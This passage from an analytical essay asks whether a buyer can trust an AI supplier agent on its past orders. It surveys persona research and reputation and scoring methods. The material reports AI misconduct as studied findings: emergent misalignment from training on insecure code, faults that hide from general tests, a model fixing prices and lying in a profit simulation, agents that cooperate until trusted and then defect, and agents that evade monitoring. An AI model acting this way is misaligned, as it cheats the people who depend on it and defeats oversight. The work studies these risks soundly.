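Even if the supplier is honest and never alters its agent, the forty good orders could have two explanations. The model may have a careful, honest character that will also guide how it handles the laptop order. Or it may play a careful, honest sales clerk only when the text it is given suggests that role. Researchers disagree about how much stable character lies behind such a persona.

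### Role-play with nothing underneath

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. A model that has learned to predict text continues a script plausibly, so if the script opens by describing a polite assistant, the most likely next lines are a polite assistant's. The conversation then adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can lead the model into a role its designers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. On this view, a chatbot's behaviour doesn't reveal its true nature, whether it threatens a user or keeps its promises.

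The model may not settle on one role. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that agrees to think of an object while a person asks yes-or-no questions. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Similarly, forty honest replies fit both a clerk who is always honest and one who is honest until a large payment arrives, and the model may not have settled on either.

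An agent can avoid this by recording its choice, for example in hidden notes. A supplier's agent with a stored rule about refunding overcharges has more to keep it in one role than a chatbot that starts with an empty context.

Shanahan and colleagues deliberately discuss models before the extra training that turns them into commercial assistants, so their argument applies less directly to the supplier's agent. They also accept that the difference between playing a role and really acting matters less once an agent can send emails. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) makes the same point about an assistant that makes purchases. A buyer whose laptops never arrive loses just as much whether the agent was stealing or only playing a thief.

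### One persona selected from many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, give training a larger role in *The Persona Selection Model*. They divide it into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text and so learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. In post-training, developers train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, which selects and refines one of those characters, "the Assistant".

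Each training example works as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues compare this to updating probabilities, although they think the strictest version of the comparison goes too far:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the trained answer

Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.8 to an Assistant persona that is honest whatever the sum and 0.2 to one that is honest only about small sums. Training the model to admit a shortage on a $100 order doesn't change these weights, because both personas would admit it. If the second persona would admit a shortage on a $40,000 order only half the time, training on that example raises the first persona's weight to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.89. Developers therefore face the same problem as the buyer, since easy cases, in which both personas act alike, don't help tell them apart.

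*The Persona Selection Model* argues that training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the text the model reads narrows this range further. It does not claim that training produces one persona that is consistent in every context. For instance, a prompt filled with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can make a model obey the next one.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant character explains all of the model's behaviour. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas for some purpose, such as keeping users engaged. If the shoggoth view were right, years of good conduct by the Assistant might reveal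 little about how the model would act when it stopped playing that character.

One experiment suggests that training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message that offered a harmless probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 such prompts, the same model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The trained preference affected the text even when the model was completing the user's words, which counts against the view that the preference belongs only to the Assistant's role.

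### Can developers train a character that lasts?

Some developers try to give their models values that hold up in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have and is used in training them. An earlier version listed separate principles. The current one explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company thinks a model needs to understand them to use good judgement in new situations. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the character it describes.

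*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the approach can work. The researchers trained models on written descriptions of a character and on artificial text in which the model reflects on itself. The resulting characters withstood hostile prompts better than characters created by a system prompt or by adjusting the model's activations. Carefulness that comes from training should therefore survive more changes of context than carefulness that comes from the supplier's instructions, but the buyer can't tell from forty orders which kind it has seen. Withstanding hostile prompts also doesn't show that an agent would turn down a profitable chance to cheat.

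This third view is compatible with persona selection, because Marks and colleagues themselves describe the constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of character for a model to enact. The disagreement is mostly about how firmly training can fix that character.

### Directions inside the model, and drift away from the Assistant

Researchers can look for a persona in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main dimension along which the averages differed. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant lay near one end of this dimension, and fantastical roles such as bard and ghost lay near the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

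They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for ordinary assistant behaviour. This gives a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and a reply's position along it measures how much the model is acting as its usual assistant.

The direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting it. Models told to play a harmful character gave harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question without the character. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations of two models from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the models did no worse on four tests of ability. They also found nearly the same pattern of roles in a version of one model without post-training, which fits the claim that post-training selects from existing characters.

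To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position relative to that persona, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, although that message depends on the conversation so far.

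This is fairly good news for a buyer, because an order for laptops is a bounded, practical request, the sort that kept these models in their usual persona. It would probably be better to leave emotional remarks out of the order.

But the axis doesn't measure honesty. A reply's position on it correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model answered a later harmful question, and roles equally far from the Assistant, such as "angel" and "demon", could behave very differently. An agent might also cheat without leaving its usual persona. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

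These measurements also miss much of what happens inside a model. Differences between roles accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, add that such methods usually start from a human word for a trait. If a model's behaviour depends on a distinction that people have no word for, a search for traits such as "honest" or "careless" could miss it.

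### When a narrow lesson changes conduct broadly

If a model's traits belong to a persona, changing one trait should affect others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

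Persona selection explains this. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, so training a model to do this makes a malicious Assistant more likely, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class is just being helpful.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports similar results after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, and found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the versions trained on bad advice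 behave better.

A little further training also seemed to repair the damage. Thirty-five training steps on secure code, each with four examples, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the problem from general tests, while prompts that resembled the original bad training still brought it out. A faulty agent could therefore be retrained, pass every general test and still have the fault.

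In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained the same models on secure code as a control. The table gives average scores from a judge model, where 100 is the best behaviour.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
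| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

They also asked each model to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, ten times per question. Their measure of how well repeated answers agreed fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so even harmless training made the characters' answers much less consistent. A supplier that trains its model on past sales conversations could cause a similar drop without noticing, because the average quality of the answers may hardly change.

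Researchers still disagree about why training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misaligned more broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists explanations based on personas, the intention implied by the data and the training process, and says that differences between experiments have prevented a fair comparison. Nadaf found directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model, but removing them also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the same code presented as teaching material, so the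 explanation based on intention didn't hold there.

The type of data matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents did not reliably cause the effect, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got broad misalignment from human answers to chemistry questions on an internet forum, even from the most popular answers. They also stress how much the effect varies between questions. Average harmlessness scores could be 73 on one question and 99 on another.

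These experiments concern what a model learns, and the buyer's orders don't train the agent. Still, the results suggest that some kinds of bad conduct tend to occur together. If the supplier's agent deliberately lied about a $12 overcharge, that would be a warning about the laptops, even though the two cases seem to have little in common. Forty honest answers are weaker evidence that it would be honest about the laptops, because a fault may appear only in certain contexts.

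### Do people have stable characters?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Around 2000, Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued from psychology experiments that behaviour depends much more on the situation than on character. In one experiment from the 1970s, seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. Harman suggested that character traits, as people ordinarily think of them, may not exist. Doris allowed for narrow ones, such as honesty in one kind of situation. Their case is supported by the low correlations between people's acts in different situations, which are seldom above 0.30.

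Some critics replied that most of these experiments observed each person only once, so they couldn't show how consistent any individual was. Others said that real virtue has always been rare, so the behaviour of average people doesn't disprove it. Rachana Kamtekar argued that virtue is a way of reasoning about everything that matters in a situation, rather than a set of separate habits. A student who hurried past may have been trying to keep a promise to the people waiting for the talk.

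Researchers can address the objection about single observations more easily with language models, because they can repeat exactly the same test many times. Kamtekar's point is harder to test, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

To resolve the dispute, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that a person's stable trait is a pattern of "if this situation, then that behaviour". A child who reacts differently to teasing and to an adult's warning can still have a consistent character, if each reaction recurs. For the buyer, the equivalent is P(good | *m*, *x*) across many contexts *x*, instead of one success rate.

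Several results fit this idea well. The models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments followed a clear rule, misbehaving if a prompt resembled the bad training. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a model that was trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film but behaved like the evil one of the first when told that the year was 1984. In a prisoner's dilemma, most of the models that learned how similar their partner was changed their choices predictably.

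### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Mischel and Shoda describe situations by what they mean to the person, such as being teased, rather than by where they happen. An observer can often guess which features of a situation matter because people react to much the same things. Such guesses are unreliable for language models. In two results few people would expect, a bulleted list changed GPT-5.2 from almost always cooperating to usually defecting, and an instruction to be cooperative reduced cooperation when the payoffs were small.

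An employer can't change a person's character by giving new orders, but a new system prompt can give an agent a new role. The buyer could treat the system prompt as part of the "if" in an if-then pattern of behaviour, but then the pattern has an enormous number of entries, and the buyer doesn't know which one applies.

Observing a thousand copies of a model can reveal its pattern of behaviour much faster than observing one person over a lifetime can reveal theirs, but only if the copies share a configuration. Copies with the same model name may be configured differently.

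A person's pattern of behaviour also comes from a single life and usually changes slowly, while a model's comes from the writings of millions of people and parts of it can change quickly, as the 35 training steps that repaired GPT-4o show. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent's past performance often fails to predict its future actions because its persona is trivial to switch. They compare giving an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has several distinct identities. Their argument holds for a role that comes only from a prompt, but it is too strong as a general claim. In Maiya and colleagues' tests, trained characters resisted hostile prompts better than prompted ones did, and some habits of planning and style persist across tasks and harnesses.

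### What each view predicts for the laptop order

| View | When the forty orders should be a good guide | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | When the new messages suggest the same character as the old ones | The model keeps its values even when its instructions and the conversation call for a different character |
| Persona selection | In new tasks too, as long as the usual Assistant remains active | Bad habits stay confined to the task where the model learned them, or the model pursues goals that fit no persona |
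| Robust character | In new tasks, at higher stakes and under pressure to behave badly | The model becomes dishonest when a sales target or a large gain favours it |
| If–then pattern | When the new order shares the features that affect the model's behaviour | The model's responses to those features change unpredictably from one occasion to the next |

No view passes all of these tests. The pure role-play view does not easily explain the coin experiment or trained characters that resist hostile prompts. A strong version of the robust view does not easily explain why three open models adopted harmful personas so readily, although newer commercial models may resist them better. Persona selection combined with an if–then pattern fits the evidence best, but partly because it is so flexible. If an agent behaves well with paper and badly with laptops, someone can always say that the context selected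 a different Assistant. To get a prediction that could prove wrong from the combined view, researchers must say beforehand which features of a context will matter.

To run such a test, the supplier could give its agent a stock database showing no laptops in stock, then ask for a delivery date for a $100 laptop order and for a $40,000 one. It could then repeat both requests with an added instruction to close every sale by the end of the month. An agent with robust honesty should admit the shortage all four times. If it lies only under the new instruction, its honesty depended on the prompt, and if it lies only about the large order, it depended on the stakes.

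## Can trust based on direct experience be made to work for these agents?

If an agent's honesty can depend on its prompt or on the size of an order, a buyer might conclude that tracking its past behaviour is pointless. Hu and colleagues make the most thorough case for that conclusion. They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe conduct, reward or punish it, and then decide how much to delegate next time. The loop needs eight conditions, and they argue that language-model agents cannot meet them because of their structure.

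### Eight conditions, and which of them a prediction needs

The last column covers a narrower case, in which one buyer uses a record only to predict how its own next order will go.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the buyer's prediction need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent that earned the record is the one that acts next | Yes |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct, at least within some range | Yes |
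| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | Yes, to build up a record |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community keep records | Only the buyer has to remember |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Only for the buyer's own orders |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation costs the agent something and changes its conduct | No |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Only to stop a cheat from returning as a stranger |
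| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | No |

According to Hu and colleagues, language-model agents don't meet these conditions because operators can replace any part of an agent, a prompt can change its persona, a reset can remove its memory, and copies cost almost nothing. People meet the conditions because each has a body that persists, suffers and can't be duplicated. Hu and colleagues therefore think better engineering wouldn't solve most of the problem. They also warn that scores can do harm, because users may give bigger tasks to highly rated agents while operators escape blame for failures.

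Much of this argument concerns punishment, but predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't require being able to punish it. Trust researchers have long treated prediction and enforcement as separate purposes. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) describes the purpose of a trust model as distinguishing good agents from bad ones, not making them behave well. Teacy, Luck and colleagues, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, likewise separate models that enforce good behaviour through incentives from models that predict behaviour.

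The two purposes overlap when incentives cause the behaviour. If the supplier delivered forty orders only because it feared losing a customer, the record predicts future deliveries well only while that fear lasts. But if the agent is indifferent to punishment, as Hu and colleagues argue, its good conduct must have some other cause, such as its training or instructions, and that cause may well still affect the next order.

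Hu and colleagues also warn that an agent may cooperate until it has gained enough trust and then switch. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that agents carry no expectations from one session to the next. An agent can't follow such a plan over forty separate orders unless something outside the model, such as its notes, its instructions or its operator, preserves the plan between them. The warning therefore applies mostly to operators, who remember earlier orders and respond to financial incentives.

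Some agents may also ignore a penalty because nothing in their context explains it. Yang and colleagues told the merchants in their simulated marketplace that sales depended on reputation, but not that fabrication lowered it. This may help explain why lower ratings alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour.

### How often does behaviour change?

Prediction does need persistent identity and behavioural continuity, and Hu and colleagues have a stronger case here. They point out that providers update models without notice and that giving a model a persona can make its output up to six times as toxic. They also cite a proof that, for any behaviour a base model has some chance of producing, a prompt exists that will trigger it.

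These facts show that an agent's behaviour can change, but a buyer needs to know how often and how much it changes from one order to the next. For example, even if some prompt would make the supplier's agent steal, an ordinary request for laptops may never resemble that prompt.

The monitoring of hosted models described earlier found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random, the chance of at least one in the week before the laptop order is 1.6 per cent. Even if any change meant that we knew nothing about the agent and had to assume a success rate of 0.5, the estimate based on the forty orders would fall only from 0.976 to 0.968.

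That calculation covers only changes to the model. Operators probably edit prompts and tools more often than they change the model, but there are no good figures on this. A dishonest operator would also choose when to make a change. Still, the calculation shows that a record isn't worthless just because the agent might change.

Hu and colleagues call reputation "meaningless" for agents whose behaviour isn't stationary. This is inconsistent with their claim elsewhere that trust in an agent's inner commitments is impossible but reliance on statistical regularities is only "degraded". The second claim fits the evidence better. Models do keep some habits across tasks, so even a degraded estimate of their behaviour can be better than none.

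They also argue that ratings are a poor guide even for people, whose identities are stable, because about 95 per cent of listings on one large rental platform have nearly the highest score. But generous strangers inflate public ratings, and a buyer that checks the deliveries it receives doesn't have this problem.

### Their replies to objections

One objection is that the operator can answer for the agent. Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow, because the person at the end may take the blame while having little control. It fails completely for agents that pay for their own computing and have no owner. The supplier in the laptop case is a company with an address and a bank account, so they largely accept the objection in that case, which means that the buyer's record is partly a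 record of the supplier.

They give a similar answer to the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. Shareholders, executives and employees lose money or jobs when a company's reputation suffers, so people still bear the punishment. To the objection that human identity is fluid too, they reply that nobody can copy a person, reset one to an earlier state or secretly substitute someone else under the same name.

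Hu and colleagues reply less convincingly to the objection that models are becoming safer and more stable. They say that good alignment is a trained property of a particular configuration, not of the agent as a lasting entity. That may be true, but then the obvious fix would be to keep records for configurations instead of names.

### Separate scores by context

Several other repairs address a different problem, which is that a single score mixes unlike tasks. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In its example, two agents are candidates for a security audit of software that handles $10 million in assets. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent and 30 security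 audits at 85 per cent, and experts checked the audits by hand. A single score would favour the first agent, but separate cards favour the second because they leave debugging out of the comparison and give more weight to stricter checks.

This design has not been tested in an experiment, and Chishti and colleagues say that nobody yet has a standard way to describe the checks or measure their strength. Someone must also decide where one kind of work ends and another begins.

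A program can instead learn the boundaries from the data. *A qualitative reputation system for multiagent systems with protocol-based communication* (Serrano, Rovatsos and Botia, 2012) describes a simulated car market in which 50 customers bought from ten sellers who were honest about some kinds of car and dishonest about others. One type of seller, for instance, always delivered the car if it was cheap and had low running costs, but cheated on certain mid-priced cars. The customers recorded the details of each negotiation and used a decision tree, a set of branching rules learned from examples, to learn which details were associated with cheating.

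After two negotiations per customer, this worked no better than counting each seller's successes and failures. After twenty, it worked much better if customers shared what they had learned. Customers using only their own experience caught up later. The same learning program did no better than counting when it was given only the names and outcomes, so the improvement came from the extra details.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. If a buyer distinguishes orders by just five yes-or-no features, such as whether the goods are in stock and whether payment comes first, there are 32 possible contexts. Forty orders would average 1.25 per context. A decision tree reduces this problem by splitting only where the outcomes differ, but it can't split on something the buyer never recorded, such as the layout of a message. The simulated sellers also followed fixed rules, which are easier to learn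 than an agent's erratic reactions to payoff size.

### Share evidence between contexts

Under Chishti and colleagues' cards, an agent's debugging record has no effect on how far it is trusted with a security audit. That is too strict if agents that are good at debugging are usually fairly good at security audits too. A compromise is to use results from older contexts to set a prior, or starting estimate, and then correct it with results from the new context.

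Suppose the older contexts justify a prior worth 18 successes and 2 failures, and the agent then succeeds three times and fails twice in a new context. The prior replaces the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in the beta formula, so the estimated chance of success is (18 + 3)/(20 + 5), or 0.84. Without the older contexts, the formula gives (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.57.

The better figure is the one that reflects how much the agent's true success rate varies between contexts. If it does about equally well everywhere, three out of five was probably bad luck. If its rates vary widely, the older contexts are of little help. For rates that follow a beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the weight of the prior, in observations, should be:

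*K* = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

The table applies this with a mean of 0.9 and the same five new results.

| Standard deviation between contexts | Weight of the prior | Estimate for the new context |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 99 observations | 0.89 |
| 6.5 percentage points | 20 observations | 0.84 |
| 10 percentage points | 8 observations | 0.78 |
| 20 percentage points | 1.25 observations | 0.66 |

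A weight of 20 is therefore right only if the success rates typically differ from the average by about 6.5 points. Another thousand orders for paper would make the estimate of paper's success rate more precise but would not justify a heavier prior for laptops.

The buyer needs results from many contexts to estimate how much the success rate varies between them. Its forty small orders for goods in stock come from more or less one context, so they don't show this variation. Luck also makes the observed success rates differ more than the true rates do. If the true rate were 0.9 in every context and the buyer had 20 orders in each, the observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points. The buyer has to subtract this effect before calculating the weight.

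*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this kind of doubt by using a range of priors and reporting a range of answers. It also shares evidence only between closely related tasks, so results for Python programming affect the estimate for C++ but not the one for legal work.

A range of estimates may be enough to make a decision. In the earlier example, another seller was certain to deliver the same laptops for $44,000, so paying $40,000 in advance made sense only if the chance of success was above 0.91. Every estimate in the table is below 0.91, so a buyer whose agent had this record should choose the other seller, regardless of how much weight it gives the prior.

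Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed their method for a model that starts each task in a new session, and they warn that agents with memory violate its assumptions. Sharing evidence across contexts can also fail when the new context is unusual. A dishonest operator would change the agent's behaviour when a large advance payment is on offer, so an average over ordinary contexts could greatly overestimate the agent's reliability in that case.

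The buyer might learn more by using data on other suppliers. Teacy and colleagues built a model that uses correlations in the behaviour of similar agents to assess an agent with little or no history. It can also estimate how reliable newcomers usually are, so a cheat that returns under a new name gets the score of an average newcomer. In their tests, the model was up to twice as accurate as an earlier one, but they tested it only on simulated agents and web servers. A buyer would also need a lot of data to use this approach. For example, a correlation of 0.30 between suppliers' behaviour on small and large orders, measured on twenty suppliers, is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.66.

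Weighting past orders by value is a cruder way to share evidence. The score of 0.52 for the laptops came from counting a $100 order as one four-hundredth of a $40,000 order, which assumes that an order's relevance is proportional to its price. This assumption is cautious and needs no extra data, but nothing else supports it. If experience showed that agents that handle small orders well nearly always handle large ones well, small orders should count for much more.

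### Tie the record to a configuration

Sharing evidence still assumes that the same agent produced all of it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the agent's program its identity. Its motivating example is a laptop purchase between a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent. The operator registers a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, and the agent later supplies a mathematical proof that the program now running matches the fingerprint. The proof doesn't reveal the code, so a supplier could keep its lowest acceptable price secret.

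Other designs cover more parts of the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system in which secure hardware issues a signed report on the language model, any add-on weights, the agent's code and its policy. But *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent with this hardware check can still silently acquire new tools, so it adds a certificate that lists them. Hardware reports are usually unavailable for models that another company hosts, so the second paper suggests running the declared model again on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, which gives weaker assurance.

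Once the buyer can detect a change, it must decide what to do with the old results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets a strict rule for organisations that run agents. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline for its behaviour and retest the agent before using it again.

A buyer that followed this rule might never collect much evidence. If it places two orders a week and the supplier changes something every two months, it will have at most about 17 results for the current version. If all 17 orders succeed, the score is 0.95. The table shows a compromise, in which the forty old successes count as ten after a change.

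| Treatment of the forty successes | Score just after the change | Score after three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Count them as ten | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Discard them | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The discount should depend on how much similar changes altered the agent's behaviour in the past, which the supplier can estimate much more easily than the buyer.

Hu and colleagues favour binding an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its configuration, but they say this leaves open how fine-grained the fingerprint should be. If it covers the system prompt, correcting a spelling mistake creates a new agent. Including memory is worse, because an agent that saves a note after each order would lose its track record each time. But if memory is left out, the fingerprint would stay the same when an agent learned from one customer's high rating to hand out refunds.

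A fingerprint also can't reveal a trap that was there from the start. For example, if a harness rule sends large orders to a dishonest prompt, every order would still come with a valid proof.

### Detect sudden changes

A buyer without access to the configuration can only watch for changes in the results. Serrano and colleagues tested this by suddenly reversing which cars their simulated sellers cheated on. The buyers who recovered fastest deleted their whole record as soon as a prediction failed in a situation where it had previously been right. They did better than buyers who gave old results less weight or kept only the last 500 or 1,000.

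That rule suits sellers who always behave the same way in the same situation. A language-model agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would trigger it about once every twenty orders, even if its behaviour had not changed.

When such an agent fails, the buyer can compare two explanations, that the agent has changed for the worse or that this is one of its usual occasional failures. Suppose the agent normally succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and a harmful change would reduce this to 50 per cent. A failure is then 25 times as likely if the agent has changed. If the buyer first thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a change, one failure raises that estimate to 20 per cent and a second failure in a row raises it to 86 per cent. The buyer could switch to smaller orders after the first failure and stop after the second.

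The weakness of relying on direct experience is that something has to go wrong first. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the critics of reputation) proposes looking for earlier signs, such as changes in how often an agent calls its tools or completes its tasks. The proposed system sends these records to a regulator, but ordinary customers don't see them.

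### Probe varied contexts

The buyer can choose orders that are likely to reveal failures instead of waiting for them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns against treating the results of such tests as a failure rate. Zhao compares a driving lesson, where the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, with a driving test, meant to resemble normal driving.

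Suppose that 90 per cent of a buyer's orders are routine and 10 per cent are awkward. The buyer places 10 routine trial orders, which all succeed, and 30 awkward ones, of which 24 succeed. The trial success rate is 85 per cent, but the rate weighted by how often each kind of order occurs is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80, or 98 per cent. If the buyer knows that an order will be awkward, the relevant rate is 80 per cent. Zhao argues that a claim about reliability should therefore specify the users, the conditions of use and the version of the system.

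Spreading trials over many contexts also makes them more informative. Suppose the average success rate across contexts is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An estimate of that average from forty orders in one context has a typical error of about 11 points. With four orders in each of ten contexts, the error falls to about 5.5 points, and the results also give some indication of how much the contexts differ.

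Probes cost money and can fail in ways that more data won't fix. The agent may recognise them as tests. The buyer can also vary only the features it has thought of, and few would think to test whether bullet points make an agent less cooperative.

### Can language models make use of a record?

If the buyer's own agent is a language model, it must also read the record correctly and act on it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell from past answers which of their peers to believe. The researchers first trained small models on mathematics and programming questions that two peers also answered. One peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other had always been wrong. When the researchers made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable peer right on the current question, the models' accuracy changed by at most 11 percentage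 points. Models that relied on the history would have done far worse, so these models were mostly ignoring it.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. A model first saw only the history and described how reliable each peer was. It then answered the new question using this description and the peers' current answers. With this method, large models picked out the reliable peer more than 85 per cent of the time. In one test, three of four peers gave plausible but wrong answers to 40 hard science questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 90 per cent correctly by itself, answered all 40 correctly.

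The researchers fixed the peers' reliability in advance, and in that test they made one peer always right by giving it the correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can read a peer's record, but it wasn't designed to show that past reliability lasts. After Gemini 3 Flash had learned to use the peers' history, the researchers reversed the peers' reliability, and the model's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues warn about relying too much on peers that later fail or come under someone else's control.

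Other tests share this limit. In *DRF* (2025), a system that filters agents by reputation, the researchers used prompts to give agents high, medium or low ability. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) bases each agent's trust on first-hand evidence and uses reports from others only to adjust it, which suits a buyer with its own record. But its main comparisons used five identically configured agents.

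Even an accurate trust score may not improve a decision. In the repeated negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied, honest agents usually gave the secret saboteur the lowest trust score. Every negotiation included a possible deal that met all the honest agents' minimum terms and could pass without the saboteur's vote. Yet when the agents received trust scores without instructions for using them, between 47 and 65 per cent of negotiations ended without agreement. The scores alone did not significantly increase agreement in any of the main comparisons.

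Grok 4.1 Fast did much better when its instructions explained how to use trust scores in proposals and votes. In the easier of two settings, its agents reached agreement 45.5 per cent of the time without trust scores, 35.5 per cent with beta scores alone and 68.5 per cent with beta scores and instructions. The instructions didn't help when every score was fixed at 0.5, so the information in the scores mattered. With its best method, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did, but gained less from doing so.

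The agents' written reasoning suggests why accurate scores weren't enough. Some honest agents rejected an acceptable offer from a trusted party because they hoped for a better one later. Others assumed the deal was bound to fail because the saboteur opposed it. A buyer's agent could make similar mistakes with the laptop order's value-weighted score of 0.52, so the buyer should also tell it what to do at that score, such as refuse to pay in advance.

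### When to limit the agent instead

Hu and colleagues would rather make reputation unnecessary. Besides binding identity to configuration, they want software to monitor agents continuously and restrict or stop any that depart from their declared behaviour. They admit that agents may learn to evade this monitoring and that it might hinder useful work. Operators and platforms would also have to install most of these controls. A buyer can more simply limit its losses through the terms of the deal.

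In the laptop order, paying on delivery instead of in advance greatly reduces the need for prediction. With payment in advance, the supplier is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 0.91. The beta formula needs ten successful orders of the relevant kind, with no failures, to exceed that figure, and no firm will make ten trial purchases of $40,000. If the supplier accepts payment on delivery, and a failed delivery costs the buyer $500 in delay before it turns to the $44,000 seller, the chance of success only has to be above 0.11, and even an unknown agent's score of 0.5 exceeds that.

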